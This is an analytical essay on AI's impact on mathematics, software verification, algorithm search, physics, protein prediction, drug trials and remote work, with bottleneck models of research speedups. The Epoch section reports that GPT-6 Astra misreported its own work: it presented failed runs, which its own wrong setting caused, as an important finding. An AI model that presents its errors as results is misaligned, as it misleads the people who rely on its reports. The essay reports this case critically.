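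People began doing this with the Riemann proof almost at once. By 30 November, McBurnett had collected several efforts, nearly all made with help from AI. A team at Anthropic had cut the 17 million lines of Lean to about 300,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had published a 265-page explanation, and Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University a 73-page account that marks the steps it assumes without proof. The company Axiom had extended the method to related functions, although its result still depends on three published theorems that it hasn't formalized.

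Weinreich doubts that this amounts to human understanding. He points out that Tao's explanation of the Jacobian counterexample drew on AI-generated ideas, and he compares the mathematician's role to that of a novice who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, copying each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure to win one game or draw both, but has only relayed the grandmasters' moves. Weinreich believes that people come to understand an argument by writing it up themselves.

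His comparison fits someone who passes on an AI's explanation without understanding it, but not a reader who can use the ideas on a new problem. Using them that way is a reasonable test of understanding. It is too early to apply that test to the Riemann proof.

### Conjectures and definitions

Klainerman expects that people will still choose the questions and invent the concepts. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, disagrees. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, he predicted that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics as a whole, proposing conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. He has stopped taking graduate students and is on leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

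Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible because of its effect on young mathematicians, but he also argues against the prediction itself. When AI solves a famous problem, people have already stated the question, developed the concepts and supplied many of the methods. Models learn from finished texts, which leave out most of the thinking that led to new concepts. He asks what measure of success anyone could have used to train a system to invent calculus.

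Current tests can't settle this. *First Proof* (2026) covers only the last and best-defined stage of research, when the question and framework already exist. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

The lack of a checker is an obstacle to training, but there may be partial substitutes. A good definition often shortens many proofs, and a computer can measure their length and confirm that the shorter proofs are valid. Proof length would capture only part of what mathematicians value, since a system trained only to shorten proofs might invent compact, unreadable definitions. Still, the possibility of using it in training makes Tsimerman's prediction harder to dismiss than Klainerman suggests.

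### Little change outside mathematics

The Riemann hypothesis has changed almost nothing outside mathematics so far. People who needed it for practical purposes could already assume it was true or use methods that didn't depend on it.

The Miller–Rabin test, for example, checks whether a large number n is prime by doing a calculation with n and a smaller number, called a base. If n isn't prime, at least three quarters of the possible bases will reveal it. If the Riemann hypothesis also holds for Dirichlet L-functions, as Alpöge's note announces, trying every base up to 2(ln n)² proves whether n is prime. For a number of 2,048 binary digits, that means about four million bases. Trying 40 random bases leaves less than one chance in 10²⁴ of missing a number that isn't prime, so nobody has a practical reason to switch. Leech and colleagues had already judged the weaker theorem from October to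 have no practical use, for much the same reason.

The proof's visible effects have been among mathematicians. Hundreds of them crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge on 1 December to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided who should get its $1 million prize for a solution, because its rules predate AI.

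Other AI results may have more direct consequences. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a page of news summaries, cites a *Washington Post* report that technology companies are speeding up encryption upgrades after US government warnings about an unpublished AI discovery in mathematics. The site labels the story a rumour, and its summary does not connect the discovery to the Riemann hypothesis.

### The end of the heroic age

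In an interview a month before the Riemann announcement, Tao said that mathematics was leaving a heroic age and entering an industrial one. His example of a hero was Andrew Wiles, who worked in an attic for seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem. McBurnett notes that physics and biology made this change long ago, and that some particle physics experiments have thousands of authors.

Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced the Jacobian counterexample in July 2026 and the Riemann proof in November, having found both with Claude. Either would have made a mathematician famous. He wrote that Claude had far outpaced him near the end of the Riemann proof, though Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the result seems to have needed his expertise. Nobody can yet say how much another good mathematician would have achieved with the same access, or how much Claude would have achieved without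 him.

The companies don't agree on whom to credit either. OpenAI has named itself as the author of its results since May, Anthropic lists Claude, and Google DeepMind still names its researchers. David Holmes, who helped write a declaration on AI that thousands of mathematicians have signed, told Quanta Magazine that authorship used to combine having the idea, writing the text, taking responsibility for mistakes and being able to answer questions, and that readers judged an author's ability by the result. An AI system can do some of these things but not all.

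This makes individual achievement weaker evidence of ability. Counts of papers and prizes were already an imperfect guide. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI, so a long list of theorems may also reflect the author's tools. A lead that took decades to build can also disappear quickly. Hugo Duminil-Copin, another Fields Medallist, said that OpenAI's October release had "annihilated" his field.

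Some mathematicians could still contribute far more than others, but in other ways. Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for explaining and organizing what others have proved. People may differ as much in those abilities as they did in finding proofs, but judging who is best at them will take longer than checking a theorem. Differences in access to AI may also matter more. First Proof reports concerns that the cost of computing could become a barrier to basic research, and the most capable models are often available only inside the companies that built them.

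## Practical problems that can be checked almost like proofs

Engineers and scientists can check answers to some of their problems nearly as well as mathematicians can check a proof. Programmers can prove that a program meets its specification. Chip designers can confirm that a faster circuit gives the same outputs as the old one. Theoretical physicists can compare a calculation with a known answer, and biologists can compare a predicted protein shape with a measured one.

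The table roughly rates these problems on the features identified in the argument from mathematics. The last row rates how well the specification captures what people want, because an answer can pass a perfect check and still be useless. Verified software comes with a formal proof, while tested software has only passed a set of examples.

| | Verified software | Tested software | Algorithms and circuits | Physics calculations | Protein structures |
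|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the check | low once a proof exists | very low | usually low | low with an answer key, high without one | high, since a laboratory must measure the shape |
| Reliability of the check | very high | moderate | exact for formulas and circuits, lower for real-world performance | high, though answer keys contain mistakes | high |
| Noise | none | little in the tests, more in human reviews | none or moderate | none | small measurement errors |
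| Opponents | attackers, but the proof covers every input | attackers, who look for untested inputs | none | none | none |
| Accumulation | strong until the code changes | moderate | strong | strong | strong |
| Fit between specification and purpose | good for narrow properties | often poor | good when the aim is to do the same job faster | good for the calculation, poor for choosing it | good for the shape, poor for finding a drug |

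### Proving an operating system correct

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating system kernel. This kind of kernel, unlike Lean's, controls how other programs use the computer's memory and processor, so a bug in it can expose everything else on the machine. Klein (2009) presented what was, as far as the developers knew, the first formal proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel always follows its specification.

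The developers wrote a precise description of how the kernel should behave, then used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that the C code never does anything else. According to the seL4 website, the proofs now extend to the binary code that the processor runs. They also show that programs can't read or change data without permission. The proof covers every input that an attacker might send, far more than testers could try.

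Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says the system had 8,700 lines of C, of which the proof covered 7,500. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for every line of code it covered. The whole project, including the design and a lot of new research, took about 25 person-years, or about 300 verified lines per person per year.

A test of CompCert, cited by the seL4 developers, suggests what such effort can achieve. CompCert is a verified compiler, which translates C programs into instructions for a processor. Researchers used about six years of processor time to look for cases where its verified parts produced wrong code, and found none.

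The developers still test seL4. Some tests check the proof's assumptions, such as how the hardware caches data. Others run code that the proof already covers, to see whether the specification matches what people expect.

### Verified programs that promise very little

AI can now do much of the proving. For example, under supervision, Claude wrote the proof checker Con-leche and proved it sound. But somebody still has to specify what a program should do, which is surprisingly hard even for simple tasks.

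A specification for a program that finds the largest number in a list might require the result to be at least as large as every number in the list. But a program could meet that requirement by returning a number bigger than all of them. Requiring the result to be in the list as well fixes this, but then no program can meet the specification for an empty list, so that case needs its own rule.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how much verification proves about AI-written programs. They recreated an existing method in which a model writes a program in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and then has it translated into Python. Using Claude Opus 4.7 on a set of simple exercises, they found that the verifier accepted 99.1% of 1,640 programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs included no statement of what the output should be. For those programs,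 the verifier had confirmed little more than that they were well formed and would eventually stop.

Only 1.9% of the accepted programs referred to a separately written specification. That figure is harder to interpret, because a program can state a sensible requirement without one, and a separate specification can be trivial. The method's prompt also didn't ask for a general statement of the result. So the experiment mainly shows that a 99% acceptance rate can mean very little, and it is weaker evidence of how well AI could write specifications if asked.

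In Vempaty and colleagues' system, one AI agent writes a specification, another writes the program, and a third tries to prove that the program meets the specification. On two sets of exercises, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. If the tests and the software tools were right, those specifications had missed part of what the exercise required. On the second set, only 7.8% of 6,870 attempts succeeded from start to finish. Models newer than Opus 4.7 would probably do better.

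Mathematicians can often reuse a formal definition that experts have already examined, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis, but a new program usually needs a new specification.

### Code that passes its tests and is still rejected

Most software is tested but not proven correct. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three open-source projects. Nearly all had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

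The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted and approved only 68% of them, so human review is a noisy check. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some broke the project's conventions or damaged other code, and some didn't fix the original problem.

The result is better evidence about the tests than about what AI can do. The AI systems in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and they could not revise their work after a review, as human programmers normally do. METR thinks better prompting might solve many of the problems.

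The coding company Cognition built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision to accept or refuse a change. More than 20 maintainers wrote down their criteria for that decision, spending over 40 hours on each task, according to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The first version had 150 tasks, so the criteria took at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work.

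One task asks for a new function that handles every warning message in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so an ordinary test can't detect the difference. The maintainer still refuses the change, because if someone later modifies the function to save warnings in a file, only the first line will be saved.

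Some judgements of this kind can be automated. For example, grading software checks whether a model has written useful tests by running them on the old, broken code. If the tests pass, they aren't detecting the problem.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and tests more of the requirements that a request doesn't state. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in another, a good programmer fixes both. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score in October, at 45.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1% in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). These figures are average scores, not the share of changes a maintainer would accept. A change gets zero if it fails any essential requirement, and otherwise earns credit for its quality.

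### Searching for better algorithms

When the goal is a number that a computer can measure, a system can improve its answers without a human reviewer. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that does this by repeating a simple loop:

1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidates.
2. Language models suggest changes to some of the better programs found so far.
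3. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
4. A database stores the results, and the next round starts from the most promising ones.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection. Unlike reinforcement learning, the loop improves the programs without changing the language models.

Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices by the method taught in school takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven, and applying it twice reduces the 4 × 4 total to 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48, even when the entries are complex numbers. Anyone can verify it by expanding the 48 products and checking that they combine into the right 16 entries.

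Saving one multiplication matters because a computer can treat a large matrix as a 4 × 4 grid of smaller ones and use the same method again to multiply those. The number of steps then grows as n^2.792, compared with n^2.807 for Strassen's method. Other methods have much lower exponents for enormous matrices. Of the 54 matrix sizes AlphaEvolve tried, it beat the best known method for 14 and matched it for 38, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), so it fell short on two.

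AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google added the change to one of its AI chips after confirming that the new circuit did the same job as the old one. The old circuit served as the specification, so nobody had to write a separate specification for the check.

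A success of this kind can still have a small overall effect. AlphaEvolve made one operation in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, but this cut total training time by only 1%. The operation must have taken up about 5% of that time, so even an instant version would have saved no more than that.

By May 2026, people were using AlphaEvolve in other industries. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system raised the share of cases in which a neural network found a workable plan for an electricity grid from 14% to over 88%. It also reports that the system reduced one kind of DNA-sequencing error by 30% and improved a logistics company's routes by 10.4%. Google DeepMind chose these examples and didn't say how often AlphaEvolve failed, so they show that the method can work in many fields but not how reliably it works.

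The search can find only what the evaluator measures, and an evaluator that scores settings of an old method doesn't reward inventing a new one. In August, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) tuned about seven million parameters within an approach that researchers had used for decades, and lowered the exponent for enormous matrices by 0.000162. About 60% of this came from the researchers' own reformulation of the problem and the rest from AlphaEvolve. OpenAI's result in October lowered the exponent about 750 times as much.

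Writing an evaluator can also take longer than it seems. Google DeepMind says it set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve took many months to find the hidden constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. People often discover that they left out a requirement only when the system produces a solution that scores well by violating it.

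### Fifty calculations in theoretical physics

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations for *TheoPhysEval* from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and someone from a neighbouring field much longer. Most problems required adapting a known technique to a new case. Two correct formulas can look very different, so when the answer was a formula, the researchers chose values for its quantities and asked for a number.

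GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems for a total of $116. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27. Each model could search the web and run its own programs. Without web search, GPT-6 Astra still solved 46, apparently because it had memorized much of the literature.

Several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers seemed wrong at first but were correct. When the specialists looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. A system trained against the original answer key would have lost rewards for giving these correct answers.

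Rechecking only the disagreements can't reveal errors that the model and the answer key share. Some of the specialists had used AI to help prepare their solutions, which makes shared errors more likely. Still, shared errors are unlikely to explain much of the score, since two wrong calculations rarely produce the same number when it is hard to guess.

An answer key also makes checking look easier than it is in research. A physicist with a new calculation has to repeat it by another method or see whether it gives known results in simple cases, which can take as long as the calculation did. Finding out whether the theory describes nature requires an experiment.

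The only problem that no model solved required an equation that produces a given curve, and the intended solution depended on a loose reading of the question. Two other questions did not specify a convention, so the graders accepted every choice the models made. Even specialists writing short, precise questions sometimes did not specify them fully.

Physicists usually reach such a question only after choosing a theory and deciding what to ask of it. Chandra and colleagues say that good researchers who get stuck often find an easier problem that is just as interesting, while current AI agents are poor at this. When asked to suggest new problems, the agents tend to focus on details that people find dull. These are impressions the researchers couldn't measure. In October they knew of no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by an AI agent working alone. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2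 has since solved two open problems in black hole physics, but it's unclear from the announcement who chose the problems.

### Blind tests for protein shapes

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists can measure the shape in a laboratory, but this may take months or years. Since 1994 a competition called CASP has tested computer predictions every two years. The organizers obtain the sequences of proteins whose shapes are not yet public, and teams submit predictions without seeing the measurements.

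The main score is

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured position, P₂ is the percentage within two, and so on. If the percentages are 70, 85, 95 and 100, the score is 87.5. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, and biologists generally regard a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

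Unlike a proof kernel, which checks every answer, CASP checks a method on a sample of proteins. Those tests are enough for biologists to use AlphaFold's predictions for millions of other proteins without measuring each one, though the predictions are less trustworthy for proteins very different from those tested. The predictions can also help biologists interpret X-ray data. Andrei Lupas, a biologist, had spent about ten years trying to work out one protein's shape from such data, and his team did it in half an hour with AlphaFold's prediction.

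Even a perfect protein structure leaves most of a drug developer's questions unanswered, including whether blocking the protein would help a patient. Proteins also move, and the shape that matters may appear only when a drug attaches. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how small molecules fit against proteins, but a good fit doesn't show how strongly the molecule binds.

The strength of binding depends on the energy

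ΔG = RT ln K

where R is a constant, T is the temperature and K is the drug concentration, in moles per litre, at which half the protein molecules have a drug molecule attached. For a strong drug, K might be 10⁻⁹, which makes ΔG about −13 kilocalories per mole at body temperature. An error of only 1.4, or 11%, changes the predicted concentration by a factor of ten. A structure can therefore be accurate enough to win the competition while leaving a chemist unsure which of two molecules to make.

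She also needs to know whether the molecule will reach the right tissue, what else it will affect there, and eventually whether it works in clinical trials. She can't check any of this against a measured structure.

### Where the specification comes from

In all these fields, greater ability brings large gains once there is a good specification and an easy way to check answers against it. The hard part is then deciding what to specify. A faster circuit has to do what the old circuit did, and a protein's correct shape is a fact of nature. But someone who orders a new program has to write the specification herself, and she may not know everything she wants until she has seen an attempt.

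Ability seems to help with unwritten requirements too. On FrontierCode 1.1, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% and the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 44.2%. On version 2.0, which demands more inference about what the user wants, they scored 45.5% and 17.7%. The stronger model's score rose from 1.2 to 2.6 times the weaker one's. The newer tasks are also larger, so Cognition's figures don't isolate the cause, but they don't suggest that intelligence stops helping when requirements are unwritten. Checking does take more effort, since those scores depend on criteria that took maintainers a week of work per task.

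People can also check specifications, at least in part. Vempaty and colleagues describe a way to test a specification on outputs already known to be right or wrong. Suppose the specification for finding the largest number says only that the result must be at least 0. It accepts 0 as the largest of 5, 3 and 7, so the test exposes the flaw. But the method can catch an omission only if somebody has thought of an example that reveals it.

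## Problems where the answer comes slowly or rests on judgement

Examples can expose a bad specification only if somebody can tell good results from bad ones. Finding out whether a new drug works takes years, because researchers have to see what happens to patients. People can judge a piece of graphic design in minutes, but they do it by eye and may disagree. Slow tests delay everything that depends on them, and work that only people can grade is hard for an AI system to practise.

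### Ten months of work, three of them thinking

A bottleneck is the stage of a process that limits its overall speed however fast the other stages become. The computer designer Gene Amdahl described the effect in 1967, for programs that a computer could speed up only in part. If one stage takes a share p of the total time and becomes k times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

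1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose a research project takes ten months, with three months of thinking and seven of experiments, so that p = 0.3:

| Speed of thinking | Length of project | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 8.5 months | 1.18 |
| 10 times faster | 7.3 months | 1.37 |
| 100 times faster | 7.03 months | 1.42 |
| instantaneous | 7 months | 1.43 |

If a project takes ten months and three of them are spent thinking, thinking ten times faster saves 2.7 months, and thinking infinitely fast saves only another 0.3. The whole project can therefore go at most 1.43 times faster. If thinking took 95% of the time, as it might in mathematics, the limit would be 20 times faster.

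### Jones's model of research

A research team can also respond to faster thinking by spending its money differently. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, built a model that allows for this. He divides research into many tasks and assumes that progress is proportional to

(average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

where r is the output at each task and θ is a negative number that sets the strength of the bottlenecks. At θ = −1 this is the harmonic mean, which Amdahl's formula also uses. If two tasks each start with an output of 1 and one becomes infinitely productive, their harmonic mean rises only from 1 to 2.

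Now suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that used to take a share s of the budget. With θ = −1, progress speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)²

One factor of 1/(1 − s) comes from Amdahl's law. The other appears because thinking now costs nothing, so the team can spend that money on the slow tasks. If thinking takes 30% of the budget, the limit is 2.04, compared with Amdahl's 1.43. This assumes that money can speed up the slow tasks, but it can't always do so, for example when a trial has to run for a year.

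Jones's main examples start from a budget in which a third goes on machines and other non-labour costs, roughly the share in rich countries:

| Tasks at which AI becomes infinitely productive | Largest possible speedup |
|---|---|
| half of the tasks that machines already do | 1.44 |
| all the tasks that machines already do | 2.25 |
| those, plus 25% of the tasks that people do | 4 |
| those, plus 90% of the tasks that people do | 225 |

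In this model, the number of tasks AI can do matters much more than how well it does them. A tenfold speedup is impossible until AI takes over about half of the human tasks, even if it is infinitely good at the tasks it does. Jones expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software, where thinking is nearly all of the work, and perhaps only modest gains in drug development and particle physics.

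The table depends heavily on θ. Jones bases his value of −1 on an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which compared teams of different people. The study is good evidence that a weak colleague holds back a strong one, but weaker evidence about machines. He also points out that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced nearly as fast.

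Even the smallest speedup in the table, 44%, would raise annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%. Over 150 years, that would multiply living standards by about 47 instead of 15.

### Intelligence saturation

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu apply similar reasoning to the whole economy in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025). They divide work into an intelligence sector, which includes everything people can do remotely, and a physical sector, which includes surgery and classroom teaching as well as manual labour. AI makes the intelligence sector grow very fast. The price of a given AI task halves about every six months, while physical capital in the United States grows at 3.4% a year and takes about 20 years to double.

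Their formula for total output is

Y = (τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where P is physical output, I is intelligence output and τ is the weight on the physical sector. The number ρ depends on how easily one kind of output can replace the other, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). If the elasticity is below 1, the two are complements, and output approaches a ceiling as intelligence increases. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. In a blog post, Kording, in *Intelligence saturation*, gives the example of a baseball player with an infinitely clever brain, who would still miss some balls because his arms can move only so fast.

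A ceiling can be very high, though. The next table uses their baseline weight of τ = 0.2 and elasticities from the range they tried. Physical output stays at 1, and total output is also 1 at the start:

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the intelligence | With 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 4.4 | 10.5 | 11.2 |
| 0.9 | 6.0 | 154 | about 2 million |
| 1.33 | 6.9 | 487 | none |

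If the elasticity between physical and intelligence work is 0.5, more intelligence soon becomes almost useless. At 0.9 the gains also saturate, but only after output has grown about two million times, so the ceiling would make no practical difference. Kording and Marinescu use 0.6 as their baseline. Nobody has measured this elasticity, so they borrowed an estimate of how easily capital and labour replace each other in American manufacturing. They also chose the weight τ for illustration. Their model therefore shows how intelligence could saturate, but it can't be used to predict whether that will happen soon.

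They support the idea partly with evidence about people. For example, Lewis Terman's long study of gifted children tested two boys who later won Nobel Prizes but rejected them because their IQs were too low. As with Chollet's evidence about people with high IQs, we can infer little from this about minds far outside the human range.

A reader of Kording's post objected that poor software may be the main limit on robots. If so, better AI would speed up physical work as well, and P would not stay fixed. The price of industrial robots has fallen slowly, from more than $100,000 to about $20,000 in 30 years, but those prices don't measure how much a robot with better software could do.

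### Running fewer experiments

Better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments a project needs. In the ten-month project, instantaneous thinking leaves seven months of experiments. If the researchers also choose their experiments so well that they need only half as many, the project takes 3.5 months and the speedup is 2.9. If they need only a tenth as many, the speedup is 14. Amdahl's formula still holds, but the share of time that thinking can save is much larger than the share people spend thinking.

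Kording and Marinescu, like Amodei, allow for this. In their model, technology that turns physical tasks into virtual ones would raise the elasticity. AlphaFold has already made determining many protein shapes a virtual task, though Jones notes that AlphaFold alone doesn't speed up drug design very much.

How many experiments people can skip depends on why they run them. A chemist who is exploring can skip any test whose result she can predict. A regulator takes a different risk by trusting a prediction, and before letting a company skip a trial will probably want a long record of accurate predictions, which takes trials to build.

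### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. The company's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes the drug as potentially the first of its kind. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Biotechnology*, the company's researchers reported that they went from searching for a target to having a candidate drug in about 18 months.

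They had that candidate in early 2021. The drug then had to go through safety tests and early trials in people. In a trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. But each group had only about 18 patients, and the 95% confidence intervals overlapped, running from 11 to 186 millilitres for the highest dose and from −116 to 76 for the placebo.

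In September Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received the drug in its Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026) describes the design. The company plans to recruit 320 patients at 47 centres in China and assign them at random to the drug or a placebo. Neither patients nor doctors will know who is taking which. The main measure is how fast lung capacity declines over 52 weeks, and another is the time until the disease gets worse.

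The number of patients matters because lung capacity varies for many reasons besides the drug. Suppose the yearly change in lung capacity has a standard deviation of 250 millilitres among patients. Chance alone typically shifts the difference between the groups by about 83 millilitres with 18 patients in each group, and by about 28 with 160 in each. The last patient to join also has to take the drug for a year, no matter how intelligent the people or machines that designed it are.

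Insilico Medicine says the lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if all goes well. That would be around 2030, about nine years after the company found its drug candidate. If a conventional search for the candidate would have taken four years instead of one and a half, AI would shorten the whole process from about 13 years to 10.5, a speedup of about 1.24 times.

This calculation leaves out the choice of which drugs to test, where AI could contribute most. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI could choose candidates so well that half succeeded, companies would need to test two drugs for each approval instead of ten, a fivefold gain even if trials took just as long. Rentosertib alone can't show whether AI chooses better, and it could still fail.

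### From six freelance projects to ninety-nine

Other work gives quick results but has no exact test of quality. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to measure how much of this work AI can do. They collected 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete, in fields such as architecture, video and game development. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the same instructions and files, and people judge whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

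The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Of the failures, 46% fell below a professional standard and 36% were incomplete or malformed. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, which would be about 99 projects, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

Progress has therefore been very fast even without an automatic checker. The success rate rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, and the odds of success rose even more, from about 1 success for every 39 failures to 7 for every 10. The success rate can't rise sixteenfold again because it can't pass 100%. Some of the gain may have come from checkable skills such as coding, because an agent can often make a video or a 3D model by writing code.

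The remaining gap is hard to interpret because a second freelancer wouldn't match the first on every project either. Software maintainers, similarly, rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. The human level is therefore below 100%, and nobody can say exactly how far 41.3% is below it. The index also leaves out work that requires talking to the client during the project, which is a large part of many jobs.

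### Epoch tries to automate its own work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's employees do regularly, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research. Each piece of work was scored against a list of requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee, so 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65%.

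Work that scores 65% still needs a person to find and fix the mistakes. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what those models could do. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the task was clearly defined.

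Epoch published another round in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

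If the two rounds were equally hard, the best score rose 17 points in about a month, yet the number of tasks that Epoch could hand over stayed at zero. A simple model shows how both can happen. Suppose a task has 20 requirements, and an AI system meets each one independently with the same probability:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 1.9% |
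| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Going from 65% to 82% of requirements met hardly changes how often the system finishes the whole job, but going from 95% to 99% more than doubles it. Real requirements aren't independent or equally hard, and the last few may need a kind of judgement that the model lacks. Still, a task can seem far from automation until shortly before it is automated. Epoch had to remove one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch has now partly automated that step.

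### Do gains on checkable tasks carry over?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects AI to improve faster at checkable tasks than at others, where he thinks performance may level off lower. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), however, reports that every capability the company can measure, including less tangible ones such as code quality, has so far followed the same curve, and that the curve hasn't started to bend.

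Its evidence includes Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. The rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course during an investigation, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, made a better suggestion than the researcher 51% of the time. In April, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

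Anthropic deliberately picked moments when a person had chosen badly, so these figures don't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, though with only 129 cases a good part of it could be luck. Another Claude model judged both tests. Models tend to rate their own work more highly, so this may have raised the scores, but the bias would probably affect older and newer Claude models alike.

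Ord and Anthropic could also both be right, because abilities that follow similar curves today can still have different ceilings. Suppose two abilities start at 1% and at first grow equally fast along S-shaped curves, but one levels off at 100% and the other at 70%. When the first reaches 20%, the second is between 18% and 19%, but by the time the first reaches 80%, the second is at about 60%. The phrase "can measure" also matters, because the abilities hardest to measure are the ones most likely to lag. Anthropic says that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

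The Epoch results suggest that transfer is incomplete. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are about level on Epoch's overall index of benchmark scores, but 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. Even in fields where answers can be checked, skills don't rise together. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch's Jaeho Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 on an index of mathematics, but only 164 on one for software, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. A model's performance seems to depend on what its company chooses to train it on as well as on its general capability.

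### Walking and hammering

In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) compares this problem to one in robotics. A company can train a robot to walk in a computer simulation, where it gets years of practice in a few hours. The robotics company Figure did this, and its real robot could then walk without further adjustment. Learning to hammer a nail is harder, because the simulation has to get the forces and friction between hand and hammer right. If the simulation is slightly wrong, the robot may learn a technique that works only there. Engineers call the difference between simulation and reality the sim-to-real gap.

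Walking is easier because the floor doesn't move. Mathematics and programming are also easier, because their rules are the same in training as outside it. A proof that Lean accepts in training is valid anywhere else. But lawyers and salespeople have to deal with other people, whom nobody can simulate accurately. Lee therefore doubts that AI will cause massive disruption in most other professions in 2027 or 2028.

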